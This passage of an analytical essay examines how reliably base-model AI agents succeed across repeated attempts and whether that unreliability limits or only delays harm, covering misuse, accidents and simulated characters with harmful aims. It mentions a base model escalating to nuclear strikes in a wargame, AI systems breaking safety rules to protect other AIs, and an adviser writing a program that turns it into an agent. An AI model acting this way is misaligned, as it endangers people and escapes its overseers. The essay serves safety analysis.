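Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base fixed an average of 7.4% of the bugs per attempt. Over repeated attempts, it fixed 24.2% at least once, compared with the 45.8% expected if every bug were equally likely to be fixed. It did not fix any bug on every attempt, as expected at such a low rate.

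| Eight attempts at 500 bugs | MiMo-V2.5-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 4,000 | 1,508 | 295 |
| Bugs never fixed | 203 | 379 |
| Bugs fixed in some attempts | 215 | 121 |
| Bugs fixed in all attempts | 82 | 0 |
| Average successes on bugs fixed in some attempts | 4.0 of 8 | 2.4 of 8 |

MiMo thus fixes one group of bugs reliably and has about an even chance of fixing those in a larger group. Qwen3-30B succeeds only occasionally, and it failed more than two thirds of the time even on the bugs it fixed at least once.

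The result of a model's first attempt at a bug is also a good predictor of the result of its second. The chance that both attempts succeed is twice Pass@1 minus Pass@2. For MiMo, with a Pass@1 of 37.7% and a Pass@2 of 46.5%, this is 28.9%. MiMo's chance of succeeding on the second attempt is therefore 77% (28.9 / 37.7) after a success, but only 14% after a failure. For Qwen3-30B, the chance is 33% after a success and 5% after a failure.

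This is why each further attempt adds less. MiMo's success rate rose from 37.7% with one attempt to 46.5% with two, 53.8% with four and 59.4% with eight. If every task had the same 37.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, four attempts would have raised the rate to 85%.

The groups in the table are less distinct than they look. A bug that the model fixes 10% of the time has a 43% chance of going unfixed in eight attempts, so MiMo could probably fix some of the 203 bugs it never fixed. It would also probably fail in later attempts on some of the 82 bugs it fixed every time, since a bug with a 90% chance of being fixed has a 43% chance of being fixed in all eight attempts. Counts of bugs fixed in every attempt are comparable only when the number of attempts is the same.

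Some of the clustering may come from the evaluation itself. The faulty tests that OpenAI found would increase the number of bugs counted as never fixed, and memorized repairs would increase the number fixed every time. The borrowed opening steps could also make attempts more alike, because a helpful or misleading start would affect every attempt that used it.

How consistently an agent succeeds across repeated attempts depends on the scaffold and the task as well as the model. Qwen3.5-9B fixed 16 bugs in all eight attempts with SWE-agent and 51 with OpenHands, while the share of bugs it fixed at least once (Pass@8) rose only from 46.6% to 55.4%. There was no bug that Qwen3-30B fixed in all eight attempts with either scaffold, but it solved 5 of the 89 command-line tasks and 29 of the 830 research questions every time.

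For many bugs, success still depends on random variation between attempts. One reason, based on Shanahan and colleagues' account, may be that the model simulates a more careful engineer in some attempts than in others. A lucky first guess about where to look would have the same effect, and counting successes doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### When retrying works

A Pass@8 of 59.4% means that at least one of the eight attempts was a correct repair for 59.4% of the bugs. This is useful only if someone can identify a correct attempt, which the benchmark does with hidden tests that need almost no compute. A user without such tests who picks one of the eight attempts at random would get a correct repair 37.7% of the time. For short answers, a majority vote can help, but only if the right answer is also the most common one.

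Checking several attempts by hand can take longer than doing the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an experiment on METR's own software in which the code's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review one attempted repair. At that rate, reviewing eight attempts would take 28 minutes, while the maintainers had fixed five of the six issues themselves in 20 minutes or less.

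Some tasks have no easy way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Each additional attempt would have given the staff another design to review.

An unreliable check is a particular problem because failures cluster. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a check accepts its work. Each attempt has a chance p of ending the series with a correct result and a chance q of ending it badly. Otherwise the agent starts again. Its chance of eventual success is

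p / (p + q)

A check might accept every correct repair and 5% of wrong ones, with the agent retrying until the check accepts one. For a bug that the agent fixes on 30% of attempts, the chance q that an attempt produces a wrong repair that passes is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, and the series ends with a correct repair 90% of the time. For a bug that it fixes on 2% of attempts, the series ends with a correct repair 29% of the time. If the agent can never fix the bug, every series ends with a wrong repair that the check has accepted. More attempts therefore make the result worse on the tasks where the agent seems to need them most.

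Retrying works well only if a failed attempt leaves things as they were. If one failed attempt in ten does permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the same formula gives the agent an 81% chance of eventually fixing the 30% bug and a 17% chance of eventually fixing the 2% bug.

Benchmarks usually meet this condition. For example, each attempt in SWE-bench Verified starts from a fresh copy of the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, partly because testing humans on such tasks would have cost more. An agent that sends emails or trades shares cannot start afresh, so its Pass@k on a benchmark overstates what retrying would achieve.

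Repeating whole attempts is a poor way to complete long tasks, even if successes can be identified perfectly and failures do no harm. Under a constant failure rate, a task ten half-lives long has a success rate of 1 in 1,024, so an agent would need about 710 attempts for an even chance of completing it at least once. Each additional half-life doubles the number of attempts needed.

Checking the work in stages means the agent has to redo far less of it. If someone can divide the task into ten pieces of one half-life each, check every piece and save the state after each success, the agent needs an average of 20 attempts at single pieces. This requires checks for unfinished work, which are often harder to write than a check for the final result. For example, a test can show that a bug is gone, but it can't show whether an agent still searching for the bug is looking in the right file.

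The attempts must also be independent. At a temperature of zero, a model given the same prompt would largely repeat itself. An agent that reads its earlier failures before trying again may learn from them, or it may repeat them, as the agent in the household game did when it kept looking for lettuce in the fridge.

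## Whether unreliability limits the hazard or only delays it

An agent that fails at most of its tasks would presumably fail at most harmful ones too. This unreliability may limit the damage a base-model agent can do, or only delay it until training improves. It could also be dangerous in itself, because an agent that acts erratically can cause serious harm without pursuing any goal. The evidence supports each view for some kinds of harm and not for others.

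### The argument for a real limit

Large harmful projects usually have many stages, and an agent's chance of completing all of them is the product of its chances at each stage. MiMo-V2.5-Base fixed 37.7% of the bugs in the tests by Qin and colleagues, so its chance of fixing five randomly chosen bugs in a row is 0.377⁵, or about 0.8%. The same arithmetic applies to any series of tasks of similar difficulty, including the stages of a harmful project.

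However, many harmful tasks are short, and the person behind them can quickly tell whether they worked. A scammer who sends thousands of messages needs only a few replies and loses almost nothing when the rest fail. Retrying also helps with longer projects if someone can check each stage. With eight attempts at each of the five bugs and a perfect check, MiMo's chance of fixing all five rises from 0.8% to about 7%.

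The argument therefore also depends on some stages allowing only one attempt. An intruder who sets off an alarm, for example, may not get another try. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about agents in general in *The Hot Mess of AI*. When they averaged several of a model's answers to the same exam question, the random part of the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They consider this impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because people usually can't reset the world between attempts. This is a good reason to expect failures in fully automated projects, but a person could carry out the single-attempt stages and leave the repeatable ones to the agent.

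The last premise is that the faults come from prediction rather than small model size, so larger models would have them too. Douglas and colleagues argue this for auto-suggestive delusions and predictor-policy incoherence, and they suggest that developers might keep these faults as a safety measure. A developer could choose training data that leads a model to simulate powerful agents with false beliefs about what they control or which long plans they could carry out. These beliefs would steer the agents away from some plans. Douglas and colleagues did not test the idea, and their own proof suggests that anyone able to retrain the model on its own attempts could remove the protection.

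The premise is also weaker for an agent with tools, because tool output can correct many delusions. Nobody knows how much either fault contributes to the failures of full-sized language models. If most failures come from a lack of skill, they can disappear as models improve.

Hägele and colleagues give a different reason to expect a limit. They argue that a language model is not an optimizer before reinforcement learning, and that turning it into one takes considerable effort. They reason that systems that optimize a fixed objective have measure zero among all possible systems of this general type, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. In a rebuttal included in the critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Claude Opus 4.5 argues that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training finds them because developers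 do not pick systems at random.

Few writers treat the limit as permanent. *Cyborgism*, a post about using base models for research, comes close. It calls base models "relatively benign" because they lack goal-directedness, coherence over long texts, a firm connection to present reality, and robustness, but it expects this to last only until developers supply what is missing. In another post, *language models are not inherently safe*, the writer explains what changed their earlier view that language models might be fine as long as nobody used them to simulate agents.

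### The argument that it is only a delay

Base models have improved quickly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixes a single bug 34.2% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. This makes it 4.6 times as likely to fix one bug and more than 2,000 times as likely to fix five in a row, though its chance of fixing all five is still only about 0.5%. If it fixed each bug 74% of the time, that chance would be 22%. Moderate gains on single tasks can therefore take a long project from practically impossible to plausible within a few generations of models.

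Other trends also suggest that unreliability only delays the hazard. Developers now include records of agents in pretraining, and scaffolds are getting better. Light fine-tuning is cheap, and it more than doubled the older Qwen model's success rate. Developers also have good reason to continue. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the leading AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods.

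The fine-tuning example is limited because a fine-tuned model is no longer a base model. The example shows what people can do with the weights, which is a different risk from what the base model does when prompted. If a company offers a base model only through a text-generation service, users can change the prompt and the scaffold but not the model. If the weights are public, anyone with modest resources can train the model further, so its score as a base model is a poor guide to what people will eventually do with it.

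Adding agent records to pretraining raises a similar problem, because it changes what "base model" covers. The resulting gains support the view that unreliability only delays the hazard for base models as a class, but they do not show that a model trained only on ordinary text would improve as quickly.

Of these trends, only better scaffolds can help an existing base model without further training. Replacing JSON produced large gains only because JSON had kept the models from showing much of what they could already do. Once the layout suits a model, further gains have to come from better checks or from moving more work into the scaffold.

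Skill at single tasks may also improve sooner than steadiness over many steps. Hägele and colleagues tested this by training small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The lowest point is b, and the matrix A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. The researchers trained the networks only to predict the program's next step from its current position, both written as digits, much as a base model learns to predict text. They then let each network run on its own predictions. Larger networks ended nearer to b, but their systematic error shrank faster than the scatter between their runs. Scatter also made up a growing share of the error as the runs went on. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

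*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* dismisses this experiment as evidence about superintelligent AI because the smaller networks missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were aiming at something else. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the comparison with a base-model agent, which, like these networks, imitates goal-directed behavior by predicting the next step. The experiment is a toy, but it suggests that the delay will be shorter for brief tasks than for projects in which the agent must keep the same purpose over hundreds of steps.

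### Severe actions without a goal

Both arguments so far cover only harm that requires an agent to succeed at something. An agent can also cause harm by making a mistake, which requires no plan or memory of its earlier actions. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being severely harmful, the chance of at least one such action in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

GPT-4-Base's nuclear strikes in the wargame may be an example. Rivera and colleagues found no reliably predictable pattern behind the escalation in their simulations and concluded that it would be hard to design technical countermeasures or limits on deployment.

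Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents, and propose a way to distinguish them from the pursuit of a wrong goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent should set a valve to 50. If it always chooses 60, its average squared error is 100, all from bias. If it chooses 40 half the time and 60 the other half, its average setting is exactly right, but its average squared error is still 100, all from variance. The share of the error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. If the pipe bursts at 60, the first agent will burst it on the first attempt, and the second will eventually burst it too, with a 50% chance on each attempt.

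They measured this share in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. It rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts at a given task than in shorter ones, although success rates were similar. All of these models had post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. GPT-4-Base's choices in the wargame suggest that base models vary at least as much.

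An agent can be unsafe even when variance accounts for most of its error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the paper's measure can rate a model with almost no errors as highly incoherent, and that it rates a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied to the post, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. Another response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. An operator who knows only that an agent's errors are mostly random therefore does not know how to prevent them.

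The main objection to the erratic-action argument is that the wargame made a nuclear strike as easy as sending a message. In most real settings, a disaster on that scale would take many correct steps, and an erratic agent would probably fail at one of them. The argument therefore applies mainly where an operator has given an agent short commands with large effects, such as those that pay out money, delete records or control machinery.

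This also suggests leaving dangerous commands off the agent's list, which works even if nobody can predict how the agent will behave. An agent with an open command line is harder to restrict because it has no fixed list, and a single wrong command can erase a disk.

### Whether a misuser would choose a base model

Someone who wants to use an AI agent for harm can usually choose among several models, and post-trained models are generally better agents. The post-trained version of MiMo-V2.5 fixed 74.0% of the bugs, which gives it a 22% chance of fixing five in a row, compared with 0.8% for the base version. The difference in scaffolds is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If better agents are available, base-model agents add little to the risk of misuse.

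This substitution argument assumes that the better model will comply with harmful requests. Developers train assistants to refuse them, and a base model has had no such training, so it might attract someone whom an assistant has refused. But Rivera and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training is easy to reverse. If so, a tuned model with public weights would often still be the more capable choice.

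A base model may also be better for producing varied text. According to *Cyborgism*, further training often narrows the range of what a model can write, and variety is valuable to someone who needs only the best of many outputs. This could help someone write deceptive text, but that person would be choosing the outputs, so the model would not be working as an agent.

The argument depends on which other models are available. If developers restricted their strong tuned models while capable base models remained public, a base model might be the only option for someone intent on misuse. The risk would then depend mostly on how much that person could improve the base model with further training.

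The availability of a better model also does not prevent accidents. An operator might still deploy a base model because it is cheap, or without knowing how it differs from an assistant.

### Misuse, accidents and characters with their own ends

*Simulators vs Agents* contrasts three views of AI risk. People who see AI as a tool worry about misuse, people who see it as an agent worry about its goals, and people who see it as a simulator worry about the goals of its characters. Accidents are a separate hazard because they can happen without a malicious user or a character with harmful goals.

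Unreliability does little to limit misuse. A person can keep the goal fixed, recognize failures, restart the agent and take over the critical steps, which makes up for much of what a base model lacks. Unreliability gives more protection when a project requires skills the person doesn't have, because they can't check the agent's work. Even this protection will probably shrink as models improve, and sooner where the weights are public. For now, the better reason to expect little misuse of base-model agents is that more capable agents exist.

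For accidents, unreliability is itself the hazard, and the agent's authority limits the damage it can do. A more capable model is not necessarily safer, because an operator may give it more authority. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions but has full access to a company's systems can do more damage than one that fails constantly on an isolated computer.

A simulated character with harmful ends of its own faces more obstacles. Something in the prompt or the tool output has to evoke the character, which then has to persist and act competently without a person who shares its aims to correct its mistakes. The unreliability of current base models limits long schemes, but it is less of an obstacle to a single damaging act, which a character could carry out before the simulated scene changes.

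The limit on long schemes could weaken in two ways. A character may become steadier as the log fills with its own actions. The same harmful aim could also appear in many different characters, so no single character would have to last. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives by imitating human writing in pretraining, and that this could explain some of the misbehavior in current AI systems, such as violating safety rules to protect other AIs. If such drives are common in the training text, a new character could continue an earlier one's scheme, at least if it can tell from the log what the earlier one was doing.

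This conclusion is less certain than the other two because the tests of base models did not measure how long a simulated character keeps pursuing a goal.

### Base models as advisers without tools

If the danger of accidents comes from authority, an obvious precaution is to give a base model no tools and use it only for advice. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe careful prompting of predictive models as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They expect that a pure predictor would not, for example, turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

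Hubinger and colleagues worry most about that exception. If a prompt calls for research better than any person could do, the most likely author may be another AI, possibly one with harmful aims, and the user may not notice. They therefore recommend prompts that lead the model to predict human authors. But a prompt can give the model only observations, which can mislead. For example, a heading that names a careful expert as the author could also appear on a forgery.

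Unreliability offers little protection against harmful advice, because a single persuasive answer can be enough to cause harm. Removing the tools may make the advice worse, because the model no longer gets real observations that correct its auto-suggestive delusions. Splitting a long question into short ones and checking each answer before adding it to the next prompt would reduce this problem.

An AI adviser can also gain authority that nobody meant to give it. Rivera and colleagues warn that military decision-makers could come to rely on one and carry out its proposals with little thought, effectively leaving the decisions to the AI.

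*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates a more direct route with a story about a highly capable language model with no goals. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would ask the model for ideas, have it write code for each idea, and run all the code.

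The model gives this answer because the program looks like an effective way to get paperclips, not because it wants to become an agent. But a user who runs the program has built a scaffold around the adviser and given it a goal. In the story, the program might crash, and with a current base model it probably would. This unreliability helps only until models get better at writing such programs. To keep a model as an adviser, people therefore also have to check what it writes before running it.

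*Cyborgism* warns that work on better advisers could also produce better agents, because a good adviser, like a good agent, has to try to answer the question, keep track of a long argument, know present facts and avoid frequent mistakes. The post proposes leaving base models as they are and having a person provide the direction. With a tool called Loom, the person generates several continuations of a text, discards the bad ones and continues from the best. This uses the model's variability, but it takes skill and time, and it works only as well as the person can judge the text.

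Another proposal, Scientist AI, would replace the base model with a different kind of predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this system to a pretrained language model, since neither is directed at a goal. But Scientist AI would model the world and not just human language, and it would output only the probabilities of answers to questions.

The version in *AI Safety* allows action by separating the predictor from the agent. A scaffold plans and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty of each consequential action. Fixed safety criteria then determine whether the action goes ahead, needs further checks or human approval, or is replaced by a safer alternative. The design is also meant to avoid imitating human biases and drives, which a model trained to continue human writing may learn.

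An adviser-only rule therefore protects well against accidents that a base model would cause directly, but less well against misuse and misleading advice. It works best when a person can check the model's answers before acting on them. It is least convincing for work beyond human ability, where nobody can easily check an answer and the most likely author of a good answer may not be human.
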